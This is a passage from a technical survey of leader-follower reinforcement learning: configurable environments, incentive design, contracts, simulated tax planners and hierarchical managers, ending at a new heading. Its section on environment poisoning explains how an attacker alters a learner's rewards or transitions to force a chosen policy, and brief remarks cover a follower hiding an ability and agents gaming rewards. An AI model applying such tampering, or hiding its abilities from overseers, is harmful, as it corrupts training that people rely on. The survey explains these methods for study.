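SPMI chooses α and β using a lower bound on the improvement. The bound is the sum of the expected gains from the two moves, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the moves. The penalty is needed because the algorithm measures the gains in the states that the current pair visits, and the new pair will visit others. No step lowers the return as long as the algorithm knows the configurable part of the environment exactly.

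That caution can keep the algorithm from reaching a better configuration. Metelli and colleagues construct a case with two pure configurations and a large penalty for reaching one state. If the penalty is 100, the expected loss from it is 4.5 under either pure configuration and 12.5 under an even mixture, so a method that never accepts a lower return cannot move from the worse configuration to the better one.

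In the main experiment, a student assigns numbers to letters, and a teacher shows statements such as "A + C = 3". The student earns a reward of 1 whenever its assignment fits the statement, and can change its assignment only by a limited amount each time. The configuration determines which statement comes next. The table gives the number of steps to convergence in four of the eight versions, for SPMI and for two methods that finish one half of the problem before starting the other.

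| Version | SPMI | Policy first | Configuration first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters, values 0–1, change of 1 | 16,234 | 22,130 | 7,705 |
| Two letters, values 0–1, change of 2 | 2,839 | 2,839 | 12,973 |
| Two letters, values 0–2, change of 2 | 12,025 | over 50,000 | 15,257 |
| Three letters, values 0–1, change of 1 | 15,410 | 31,122 | 14,257 |

SPMI was fastest or joint fastest in four of the eight versions, and configuring first was fastest in three. Averaged over all eight, SPMI needed about 10,900 steps and configuring first about 14,300, so joint learning had a modest advantage. Metelli and colleagues compare final returns in plots for two of the versions, and in both, learning the policy and the environment's configuration gave a higher return than learning either alone.

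However, because the teacher may show any statement, it can raise the return without teaching the student anything, by choosing statements that the student's current assignment already fits.

SPMI assumes that configuring the environment has no cost and that the configuration stays as the algorithm set it. *Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions by treating configuration as a separate decision problem. In its example, a robot keeps being swept away as it tries to cross a river. The robot can place stepping stones, but the water may carry a stone off. In the upper-level MDP, the state is the river's current set of transition probabilities. A *model-changing action* alters these probabilities at the start of an episode, possibly with a random result. The action's reward is the highest return the robot can expect in the altered river, minus the action's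 cost.

This lets the agent accept a lower return now for higher returns in later episodes. Suppose placing a stone lowers the current episode's return by 5 and, if the stone holds, adds 1 to the return of every later episode. A robot that looks one episode ahead would not place it. With an upper-level discount factor of 0.9, a stone that holds adds a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in discounted return, so placing one is worthwhile if its chance of holding is above one half.

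The same framework can have more than two levels. Lu, Hassibi and colleagues give an example in which a legislature sets guidelines for a central bank, whose policies shape an economy. In the formal model, the upper level earns the lower level's return minus costs, although real legislatures and central banks may want different things.

### A configurator with a goal of its own

A shopkeeper who arranges the shelves also configures an environment. The shopkeeper wants profit, while the customers want to find a few items and leave. *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) extended the framework to cases like this. The leader, or *configurator*, has its own reward function and does not know the follower's. It chooses from a finite set of configurations and knows the transition probabilities of each. In every episode, the leader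 picks a configuration, the follower plays its best response, and the leader observes the states and actions. If the follower has several best responses, it plays the one that is best for the leader.

One test environment is a three-by-three grid. The follower starts at the middle of the left side, and its goal is to reach the exit at the middle of the right side quickly. The leader earns a reward of 1 for every step the follower spends in the central cell. The leader can place an obstacle there that blocks the final move to the exit with probability p.

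Ignoring the small chance that moves fail, the follower needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to get past the obstacle. A detour from the centre takes three moves, so the follower keeps trying as long as p is below two thirds. At p = 0.6 it spends 2.5 steps in the centre on average, but at p = 0.7 it takes the detour and spends at most one step there. As in the Up/Down game, the leader does best just short of a threshold that depends on the follower's payoffs, which here it has to find by trial.

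A leader could treat the choice of configuration as a bandit problem, trying each one repeatedly and favouring those with high average returns. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, adds a bonus to the averages of configurations it has seldom tried. Its *regret*, the total return it loses compared with always using the best configuration, keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

Ramponi and colleagues' first algorithm, AfOCL (action-feedback optimistic configuration learning), learns more from each episode. For every configuration, it records the follower's first observed action in each state at each step. Where it has no record, it assumes that the follower will take the action that is best for the leader. It then calculates the leader's return under these assumptions, caps the result at UCB1's optimistic estimate, and plays the configuration with the highest resulting value.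 If a wrong assumption matters, the follower will probably reach that state, and the algorithm will then record its actual action.

After K episodes, the expected regret is at most a constant times

min{ H² Σ_i (log K)/Δ_i , M H³ S² ρ },

where H is the length of an episode, M the number of configurations, S the number of states and Δ_i the leader's loss per episode from using configuration i. The factor ρ is 1 for a follower that acts deterministically and at most SH for one that randomises. The second term does not contain K, so total regret stays bounded however long the leader plays. In the grid with ten configurations and H = 10, however, that term is at least 10 × 1,000 × 81 = 810,000, while the 2,000 episodes of the experiment could not lose more than 20,000 in all. The result is therefore informative about how regret grows in the long run, and says little about its size in an experiment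 like this.

The second algorithm, RfOCL, also receives noisy observations of the follower's reward. The follower has the same reward in every configuration, so evidence from one helps predict its response in the others. RfOCL rules out any action whose highest plausible value to the follower is below the lowest plausible value of another action. Its regret bound no longer depends on M, provided that the best-responding follower visits each state with at least some minimum probability in every configuration. The bound gets worse as that probability falls and as the follower's best and second-best actions get closer in value.

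In the grid, the regret of AfOCL and RfOCL levelled off while UCB1's kept rising. RfOCL stopped choosing inferior configurations within 500 episodes, whether there were 10 or 30 to choose from. With three configurations that broke the assumption about visits, RfOCL did no better than AfOCL, though both still did better than UCB1.

Both leaders count, plan and choose from a finite list of configurations, without using gradients. The hypergradient methods can tune continuous settings, but they need a model of how the follower responds. Ramponi and colleagues also leave out the cost of reconfiguring, which could be high for a leader that tries dozens of layouts.

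A more serious limit is that AfOCL assumes the follower best-responds honestly in every episode. It stores the first action it sees and never revises it. If the follower once played an action that hurts the leader, a good configuration could look bad permanently, and the leader might never try it again.

### Finding out what a follower can see and do

The best configuration also depends on what the follower can do. A track engineer would set up a car differently for a driver who cannot handle it at high speed. In *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments*, Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2019) infer such limits from the follower's behaviour. They assume that the leader knows a large family of policies with parameters θ_1 to θ_d, and that the follower can adjust only some of these parameters while the rest stay at zero. If a robot cannot see a light, for instance, the parameter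 that links the light to its actions is zero.

For each parameter, the leader compares how well two models explain the observed actions. One leaves all parameters free, and the other forces θ_i to zero. The test statistic is

λ_i = −2 log( highest likelihood with θ_i = 0 / highest likelihood overall ).

Suppose the robot turns right 70 times out of 100 when the light is on and 50 out of 100 when it is off. A model that ignores the light gives a right turn a probability of 60 per cent in both cases, and λ comes to 8.4. If the light made no difference, λ would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time in large samples, so the leader concludes that the robot can see the light.

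Testing d parameters one at a time takes d tests instead of the 2^d needed to check every combination. This method works only if each policy corresponds to a single setting of the parameters. If two parameters are interchangeable, either can explain the behaviour without the other, so the test misses both.

A parameter may be zero because the follower can't use it or because it doesn't need it. For example, an agent that has to reach the right edge of a grid can ignore its vertical position. If the leader moves the goal to the upper right corner, an agent that can perceive its vertical position will start to respond to it. The leader therefore looks for the configuration in which the test is most likely to detect a parameter that the follower controls.

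The method assumes that the follower plays its optimal policy in each configuration. The method can show that a follower has an ability, but it cannot distinguish a follower that lacks the ability from one that has a reason to hide it and does not use it.

### How large a change makes a chosen policy the best one

Sometimes the leader knows which policy it wants the follower to adopt. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, calculate how much the leader must alter the rewards or transition probabilities to make that policy optimal. They treat this as a security problem in which the leader is an attacker who tampers with the follower's training. The attacker knows the original environment completely, including the follower's rewards, but not the follower's learning algorithm.

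Let ρ(π) be the average reward per step of policy π. The leader wants the target policy to beat every other deterministic policy by a margin of at least ε. With ten states and two actions there are 1,023 other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the leader only has to check the ten *neighbours*, which differ from the target in a single state. For the neighbour that takes action a in state s, they define

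χ(s, a) = max{ 0, ( ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε ) / μ(s) },

where μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in s. Lowering the reward for each non-target action by its χ is always enough.

For example, suppose a follower moves between room A and room B. At each step it requests one of the rooms and ends up there with probability 0.9, or in the other room with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for each step it starts in B and nothing for each step it starts in A, so its best policy is always to request B. The leader wants it always to request A, with a margin of 0.1.

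Under the target policy, the follower is in B a tenth of the time and earns an average reward of 0.1. A neighbour policy requests B in one room and A in the other, so the follower spends half its time in each room and averages 0.5. Both values of χ are therefore (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1)/0.5 = 1. If the leader subtracts 1 from the reward for requesting B in either room, each neighbour averages 0 and the target policy still averages 0.1.

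The leader can make do with smaller changes if it alters all four rewards. It can add 0.5 for each request for A and take 0.5 off each request for B. The target then averages 0.6 and its neighbours 0.5. No scheme achieves the margin with a largest change below 0.5. (The general theorem puts the minimum between 0.1 and 1 here. Its lower limit depends on how much the outcomes of different actions overlap.)

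Which scheme has the lower cost over time depends on the follower. The second costs 0.5 at every step, even when the follower does what the leader wants. The first costs 1, but only when the follower requests B. A follower that learns as it goes requests B less and less often, so the first scheme's average cost falls towards zero. The leader doesn't need to know how the follower learns. In the altered environment, departing from the target policy lowers the follower's average reward, so a learner whose average regret vanishes can depart from it only in a vanishing share of steps.

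Changing the transition probabilities is harder, and Rakhsha and colleagues show that it may be impossible to reach the required margin. Suppose the leader cannot change the rewards and can alter only what happens when the follower requests B. In room B, the most it can do is make that request always lead to A. A follower that requests B only in room B still spends one step in eleven there and averages 0.091. The target averages 0.1, so the margin cannot exceed 0.009.

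The leader could get a margin of 0.4 by swapping the effects of the two requests. The follower would then always request A, as the target policy prescribes, but spend 90 per cent of its time in B. A leader that cares where the follower ends up would gain nothing from this.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended study, lets the leader change rewards and transitions together, with a penalty on each, and finds that combining them lowers the total penalty of an attack. It also covers followers that discount future rewards, such as those using Q-learning, a common method that learns action values.

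All of this depends on control over the feedback the follower learns from. A designer who owns the follower has that control, and an intruder in its training system may have it too. An outside leader cannot subtract 1 from a reward that the follower calculates for itself, so it has to change the dynamics, with the limits just described, or offer payments.

### Teachers that generate tasks

Configuring the environment can also make a follower robust. Ramponi and colleagues observe that if the configurator's reward is the exact opposite of the follower's, the follower's equilibrium policy is the one that does best in the worst available world. In practice, such a configurator tends to produce worlds where the follower cannot succeed. For example, a teacher that earns points whenever a robot fails to leave a maze can wall off the exit, and the robot learns nothing.

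PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by training two followers, which both attempt mazes generated by a teacher network. The teacher's reward is the return of the second follower, the *antagonist*, minus that of the first, the *protagonist*. The reward is zero if a maze has no exit, because both fail, or if it is so easy that both solve it. If the antagonist solves a maze 80 per cent of the time and the protagonist 30 per cent, the reward is 0.5. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the teacher to find mazes that are possible but that the protagonist has not yet mastered, and these change as the protagonist improves.

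The difference in returns estimates the protagonist's regret in that maze. If the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist's policy minimizes worst-case regret. Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but protagonists trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes. Researchers call this approach *unsupervised environment design*.

The teacher's reward conflicts with the protagonist's, but the designer owns all three networks and set up the conflict to get a capable protagonist. The teacher in PAIRED therefore leads differently from the shopkeeper. It gains nothing from any particular behaviour in the maze, and its influence is a way to train the follower.

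Several successors do not train a teacher. Robust Prioritized Level Replay (2021) generates levels at random and trains the follower on those with high estimated regret. ACCEL (2022) makes small edits to such levels, so that simple levels develop into difficult ones. Both methods depend on estimates of regret, and in 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual estimates tracked the follower's success rate more closely than they tracked regret. Rutherford's team trained more robust followers by choosing levels according to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This score is highest for levels that the follower solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves.

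## Trained incentives: leading by changing the follower's rewards

In the two-room example, the leader could calculate how much to add to or subtract from the follower's rewards because it knew the follower's whole environment, including those rewards. A leader without that knowledge has to learn which incentives to give. It could treat giving an incentive as one more action and use ordinary reinforcement learning, but its return in that episode would contain almost no information about whether the incentive worked. This is because an incentive reduces the leader's return immediately but changes the follower only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes.

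Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, use a game called Escape Room to show the difficulty. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1. When agents could send each other rewards as an ordinary action, they solved the game in some training runs and failed in others.

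LIO (learning to incentivize others) separates the rewards the leader gives from the actions it takes. A separate network with parameters x sets the reward for each follower action, and the leader trains this network by differentiating through the follower's learning.

### The gradient of a payment

Let y be the parameters of the follower's policy and η its step size. After an episode, a follower that learns by policy gradient moves to

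y′ = y + η Σ_t ∇log π_F(b_t | s_t; y) · G_t(x),

where G_t(x) is its return from step t on, payments included. Apart from the cost of paying, the leader's return L depends on x only through y′, so the chain rule gives

∇_x L = (∂y′/∂x)ᵀ ∇_{y′} L, with ∂y′/∂x = η Σ_t ∇log π_F(b_t | s_t; y) (∇_x G_t)ᵀ.

The first factor is how the payments changed what the follower learned. The second is the value of that change to the leader, an ordinary policy gradient computed from the follower's policy and the leader's return. LOLA's leader affects the follower's return only through the game, so LOLA has to estimate a noisy second derivative. In LIO, a payment enters the follower's return directly, and ∇_x G_t is the discounted sum of the payment network's derivatives. LIO's leader also waits for the follower to update and then measures L in new games, whereas LOLA predicts the update.

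In the prisoner's dilemma of the LOLA experiments, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the follower cooperates with probability y, and the leader gives it a reward of u each time it does. The slope of the follower's payoff in y is u − 1, so its next learning step changes y by η(u − 1), and raising u by one unit increases the leader's payoff by 2η. LIO subtracts the average reward given, uy, from the leader's objective with a weight α, which lowers the objective's slope in u by αy. With η = 0.1, y = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that slope is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the leader raises its offer. Once u passes 1, the follower starts learning to cooperate.

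With α = 1, the slope is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the leader cuts its payments to zero, even though paying slightly more than 1 for a benefit of 2 would be profitable. This happens because the gradient includes the full payment but the benefit of only one learning step. The cost can therefore drive payments to zero before they have had a measurable effect, which Yang and colleagues list as an open problem.

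In most of the LIO experiments, every agent both gave and received incentives. Pairs of agents came close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Escape Room, groups of two and three came close to the best possible total rewards of 9 and 8, respectively. A version that estimated the other agents' policies from their behaviour also solved both games, though more slowly. It still needed the other agents' observations and rewards, and the knowledge that they learned by policy gradient.

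Pairing LIO with a naive learner gives a real leader and follower. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower learned to cooperate while the leader defected. Before payments, this outcome gives the leader 0 and the follower −3. A payment just above 1 is enough to sustain it, and would leave the follower with slightly more than the −2 it gets from mutual defection. A leader that pays no more than it must therefore keeps nearly all the gains.

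In Cleanup, the apple-picking game in which someone has to clean the river, one agent became the cleaner and the other picked the apples and rewarded it. At first the picker gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste. Later in training it rewarded misses too, probably because the cleaner no longer missed and the picker's reward network had stopped distinguishing misses from hits. A cleaner that missed on purpose could have collected rewards without cleaning.

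### One designer, many followers

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave the job of paying the followers to a central designer, whose objective is the followers' total reward minus what it pays them. Their method, MetaGrad, uses the same chain rule, summed over all the followers, to compute a *meta-gradient* (a gradient taken through another learner's update). The designer needs the followers' parameters and gradients, or models of the followers fitted to their behaviour.

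In Escape Room with five agents and two levers, three agents can leave and earn 30 between them. The other two lose 1 each at the levers, and the designer has to pay each of them slightly more than 1, so the best total is just under 26. With ten agents and five levers, it is just under 40. MetaGrad reached both totals. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one run out of eight, and that run used the same random seed as the search for training settings. This designer struggles because agents leave the levers untouched for any payment below 1, so it gets no sign that a larger payment would work.

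### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

The best-known trained incentive is a tax system. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others, and each maximises a utility that rises with its after-tax income and falls with its labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the workers.

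The problem has two nested levels. In the inner level, the workers adapt to the taxes, and in the outer level, the planner adapts the taxes to maximise social welfare. The workers and the planner both use ordinary reinforcement learning, and the planner does not differentiate through the workers' updates. Training this way is unstable because unskilled workers who face high taxes and labour costs may learn not to work, which gives the planner misleading feedback about its tax rates.

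Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties in stages. Workers first learned without the full penalty for labour, then with it, and then with gradually rising taxes. The planner began to optimise after about 30 million steps. Until then, an entropy bonus kept its tax rates almost random, so that workers experienced many tax schedules. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve. Even with these measures, social welfare fluctuated for much of the early training.

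In a one-step economy, the planner learned the tax schedule that economist Emmanuel Saez's formula gives as optimal. In the full simulation, where the formula's assumptions no longer hold, the planner did better than the formula. The table gives the planner's gains on two measures of welfare.

| Measure | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low incomes | 8% | 2% |
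| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The first version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), had reported a 16 per cent gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity.

One reason for the gains is that workers affect each other, which Saez's formula leaves out. When the planner raised the rate on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, and the poorest workers lost income from selling them. Workers also learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years. The planner's schedule taxed middle incomes most heavily and had a lower rate above 160 coins. Under illustrative rates of 10 per cent up to 39 coins, 60 per cent from there to 160, and 10 per cent above that, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 153 in total, but one who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 92.5. High earners in the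 simulation did this, but the planner's taxes still gave the highest welfare.

Later work casts doubt on the method in *The AI Economist* more than on the idea behind it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (who also co-wrote *The AI Economist*) point out that the method need not find a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the workers do not train to convergence for each tax policy. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the core of the method for a smaller map and shorter episodes. Even with a curriculum, their version did not beat a fixed schedule modelled on US federal income tax. They suspect that the training settings were hard to tune, so this is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the method is fragile.

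Without a curriculum, MetaGrad produced more welfare than both in that economy, over four runs per method. A run with the curriculum showed the weakness of looking only one learning step ahead. The designer first taxed skilled workers so heavily that incomes became almost equal, which raised welfare immediately. The workers then learned that earning more was pointless, and production collapsed. It recovered only after the designer changed its taxes.

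*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax policies depends on how welfare is measured and on workers responding only in the ways the simulation allows. For example, these workers could not hide income. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for real economies. A successor, *LLM Economist* (2025), uses language models as the planner and workers, but it simulates only 100 workers with fixed skills and uses a single eight-billion-parameter model.

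### Paying for results when actions are hidden

LIO's leader rewards actions, so it has to observe them. A leader that sees only results can offer a *contract*, which promises a reward for each possible outcome. It then faces what economists call *moral hazard*, because effort reduces the follower's own reward and the leader cannot tell whether the follower made any.

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the follower makes an effort and 0.3 if it does not, and effort costs the follower 1. If the leader pays m for success, effort is worthwhile to the follower when 0.8m − 1 is at least 0.3m, so m must be at least 2. At m = 2, the leader pays 1.6 on average. If it could see the effort, it would pay only 1. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, so the leader would pay for visible effort whenever success is worth more than 2, but for hidden effort only when success is worth more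 than 3.2. Between these values, hiding the effort prevents work that would be worth more to the leader than it costs the follower.

Dima Ivanov and colleagues brought contracts into reinforcement learning in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their method, the leader offers a new contract at each step of a Markov decision process, and the contract pays the follower according to the observed outcome of its hidden action. They proved that alternately improving the leader's and follower's policies converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its policy from any point onwards. They then replaced exact calculation with deep Q-learning and tested the method on randomly generated decision trees and a version of the Coin Game. The followers were again learners that the designers had built.

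### Differentiating through an equilibrium solver

When a leader offers contracts to several followers, the followers also respond to each other. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) gives the example of a father who asks two children to put up a Christmas tree. He comes home to a finished tree, no tree or a burnt one, and cannot tell who helped. Each child's best choice depends on both the contract and what the other child does.

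Their method trains one network to design the incentives for a whole class of games. It takes in a description of a game (for contracts, the followers' costs, the chances of each outcome and the outcomes' value to the leader) and outputs the payments. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts the equilibrium that the followers will reach. If θ stands for the first network's parameters, G for the game with payments included, σ for the equilibrium and L for the leader's payoff, the gradient is

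dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂σ)(dσ/dG)(dG/dθ).

The second part is the influence term. Backpropagation through the frozen network gives dσ/dG for this term without solving the linear system that an implicit gradient would require.

The derivative exists only if the equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly. Thoma and colleagues use *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player can gain more than a small ε by disobeying. In the *coarse* version, players must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. A game usually has many such equilibria, so the method selects the most random one.

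The contracts were tested on random games in which two followers had up to sixteen actions each. The table shows the leader's average gain compared with offering no contract, both at the predicted equilibrium and at an equilibrium found by an accurate solver. Outcomes were worth between −5 and 5 to the leader. The percentages are the share of games in which the leader did at least as well with the contract as without one.

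| Equilibrium | Predicted by the network | Accurate solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |

For correlated equilibria, four fifths of the gain disappeared, and in nearly half the games the leader would have done better to offer nothing. In the same comparison, taxes designed to spread jobs across machines lost about three quarters of their effect. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the designer network exploits errors in the equilibrium network, and they propose retraining the equilibrium network on the games that the designer produces. They can do this because they control both networks and have an accurate solver. A leader with an imperfect model of a real follower has the same problem, but discovers the errors only after it has paid the follower.

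### Independent followers

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study followers that do not affect each other, though their combined behaviour affects the leader. Each follower solves its own Markov decision process, with payments added to its reward. To avoid the follower's Hessian, the algorithm chooses the payments and a policy for each follower together, under the constraint

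Σ_i [ V_i(π_i; x_i) − V_i*(x_i) ] ≥ 0.

V_i is follower i's return from policy π_i under payments x_i, and V_i* is the highest return the follower could get. No bracket can be positive, so the constraint holds only if every chosen policy is a best response. If a follower has several best responses, the algorithm picks the one the leader prefers. Wei and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change helps, but a problem can have many such points.

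In one example, the first follower needs a payment of 1 to do what the leader wants, and the second needs 2. The leader gains 5 if one of them complies and 6 if both do. Its best plan is to pay the first follower 1 and the second nothing, for a profit of 4. But if it starts by offering each follower 0.5, neither complies, and any small cut in the payments saves money. A leader that follows the gradient from there ends up cutting both payments to zero and earns nothing.

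Their main experiment had a similar problem. Two robots on a grid could earn 10 at their preferred goal or 8 at others, and the leader wanted both to end up at the goals worth 8. The leader's final scores from three different sets of starting robot policies were 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94. The highest score came when the robots started out already doing what the leader wanted. These starting policies exist only inside the calculation. A leader that knows the robots' decision processes can therefore try many of them and keep the best result, but one that has to experiment on real followers cannot choose where they start.

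### When payment can change a choice

Suppose the follower would lose Δ, measured in its own reward, by doing what the leader wants instead of what it prefers. The leader can pay at most B, and one unit of payment is worth v to the follower. Payment can change the follower's choice only if

vB > Δ.

When the two sides are equal, the follower is indifferent, and whether it complies depends on how it breaks ties. If the leader cannot see the follower's action and pays for an outcome instead, the left side becomes vB(q − q′), where q is the probability of that outcome if the follower complies and q′ is the probability if it does not. In the contract example, v = 1, q − q′ = 0.5 and Δ = 1, so the minimum payment is 2. If the outcome is equally likely whether or not the follower complies, no payment is large enough.

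Yang and colleagues designed the LIO experiments to satisfy this condition by setting the maximum incentive higher than the penalty for cooperating. In Escape Room, the maximum incentive was 2 and the penalty for pulling the lever was 1. If the penalty were 3, a follower that best-responds would ignore every incentive the leader could offer. A follower that learns step by step would also end up refusing to pull the lever, but each incentive would slow that change, so LIO's influence term would stay positive for a while. The leader could therefore keep giving incentives for an effect that would not last.

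If the follower has no use for the leader's currency, v = 0 and the left side is zero whatever the budget, so any follower with something to lose refuses. LIO avoids this by adding the payment directly to the number that the follower maximises, which makes v = 1, and the follower cannot refuse the payment. A designer who owns the follower can do the same. If the follower has its own goals, it values a payment only for what it can do with it, and a payment it can use also gives it more means to pursue those goals later.

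The budget may also run out while the stake remains. In the corridor example, a budget of 5 is nearly six times what the prize is worth to a follower in the left cell. But keeping the follower there takes about 0.086 per step, so the budget lasts only about 58 steps, and the follower then goes and takes the prize.

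## Hierarchical reinforcement learning: managers that direct workers

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* trains a leader, called the *manager*, and a follower, called the *worker*, within a single system. The manager sets a new subgoal every few steps. The worker gets a reward for reaching the subgoal and learns how to do so by ordinary reinforcement learning. The manager learns from the reward for the whole task. Making the leader the source of the follower's reward, which is possible when a designer owns both agents, can avoid two problems with payments. A leader that pays its follower can run out of money, and a follower with other interests can refuse the payment.

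Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this arrangement in 1993 as *feudal reinforcement learning*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, calls the systems built on it "feudal methods". In the original proposal, each level set goals for the level below without specifying how to reach them, and the environment's reward was completely hidden from the lower level.

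Subgoals help most when rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to get past lethal traps and pick up a key before scoring any points, so an agent that learns only from the score gets almost no feedback. A manager that sets the subgoal "reach the ladder" gives the worker feedback long before it scores.

### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a manager and a worker from neural networks. One network turns each screen of the game into a list of numbers s_t, and the manager outputs a vector g_t, the direction in which those numbers should change over the next c steps (ten in the experiments). The worker's reward for following the manager is

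r_t = (1/c) Σ_{i=1..c} cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}).

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The worker maximises the game's own score plus α times this reward, where α is a weight.

The manager's update is

A_t ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t),

where A_t is the manager's advantage. Suppose the manager points east and the state moves north-east, so the cosine similarity is 0.71. If the return was better than expected, the manager turns its future goals towards north-east, and if it was worse, away from north-east. The manager learns from where the worker ended up, without any derivative through the worker's policy or learning.

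Vezhnevets and colleagues show that this update is a correct policy gradient if the worker's movements scatter around the manager's direction according to a particular bell-shaped distribution. A Stackelberg leader has to find out how its follower responds, but this manager's update assumes that the worker moves roughly in the direction the manager sets, and the worker's reward trains it to do so.

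In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system solved the first room in under 200 million steps, reached several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. An ordinary recurrent network needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million steps. Two of the manager's learned subgoals were the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand. On *Frostbite*, the best version scored about seven times as much as the rest. But the ordinary network did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*, and the two were level on *Hero* and *Space Invaders*. The Atari learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show what each system can reach when well tuned.

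Another version kept the same networks but trained the manager's goals with gradients from the worker's actions, and didn't reward the worker for following those goals. It did much worse, because the goals no longer had to mean anything. Hiding the game's score from the worker, as Dayan and Hinton had proposed, also reduced performance, but less. The best worker was therefore rewarded both for following the manager's goals and for increasing the game's score, which the manager was also maximising.

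FeUdal Networks remain a point of comparison. *HERAKLES* (2025), a study of language-model agents that build up skills, uses them as a baseline.

### A worker that keeps learning

The manager's task changes as the worker improves. Suppose a target is 2 metres ahead and an unskilled worker covers only half the distance it is asked to. The manager asks for 4 metres, the worker covers 2, and the manager records that asking for 4 reaches the target. Once the worker has learned to cover the full distance, the same request takes it 2 metres past the target, so a manager that trains on the old record would learn to ask for too much.

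The manager could discard old records and learn only from fresh experience, as FeUdal Networks do, but this takes many more steps. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, which corrects the old records instead. HIRO keeps the worker's recorded actions and their outcome, but replaces the goal with one that would lead the *current* worker to take the same actions. In the example, it changes the 4 to a 2.

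To find the new goal, HIRO tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that actually happened, and eight random goals near that change. It keeps the candidate with the smallest value of

Σ_i ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g_i)‖²,

where a_i is the recorded action at step i and μ(s_i, g_i) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state, given what remains of the candidate goal. The calculation needs the worker's current policy, which the designer has.

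HIRO also simplifies the goals. The manager sets a target change in the raw observations, such as the position of a robot's body and limbs, and the worker's reward at each step is the negative of the remaining distance to that target. The worker can therefore start learning before the manager has learned which goals are useful.

The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In Ant Gather it collects apples and avoids bombs, and in Ant Maze it navigates a bent corridor. In Ant Push it must walk round a block and push it out of the way, and in Ant Fall it must push a block into a chasm and cross over it. No code for FeUdal Networks was available, so Nachum and colleagues added three features of FeUdal Networks to HIRO, first separately and then together. The table shows average reward for Ant Gather and success rates for the other tasks after ten million steps.

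| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With the FeUdal manager update | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With rewards for direction | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With goals in a learned space | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These tasks suit HIRO because an ant's position is already a sensible goal, unlike the pixels of an Atari screen. A single policy without a manager made almost no progress on the ant tasks.

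Relabelling mattered less than the argument for it suggests. HIRO still did quite well without it on the easier tasks, and the clear benefit was in Ant Push and Ant Fall. Training the worker first and then freezing it, which also keeps the manager's records valid, worked better than relabelling in Ant Gather but worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to learn new movements as it reached new places. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found support for the method. Relabelling sped up learning in a U-shaped ant maze, and HIRO's version did better than "hindsight" relabelling, which replaces the goal with whatever state the worker reached.

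HIRO's manager is still a naive learner, because it does not choose goals for their effect on what the worker will learn next. Relabelling only updates the manager's records to match what the worker has already learned.

### Workers with preferences of their own

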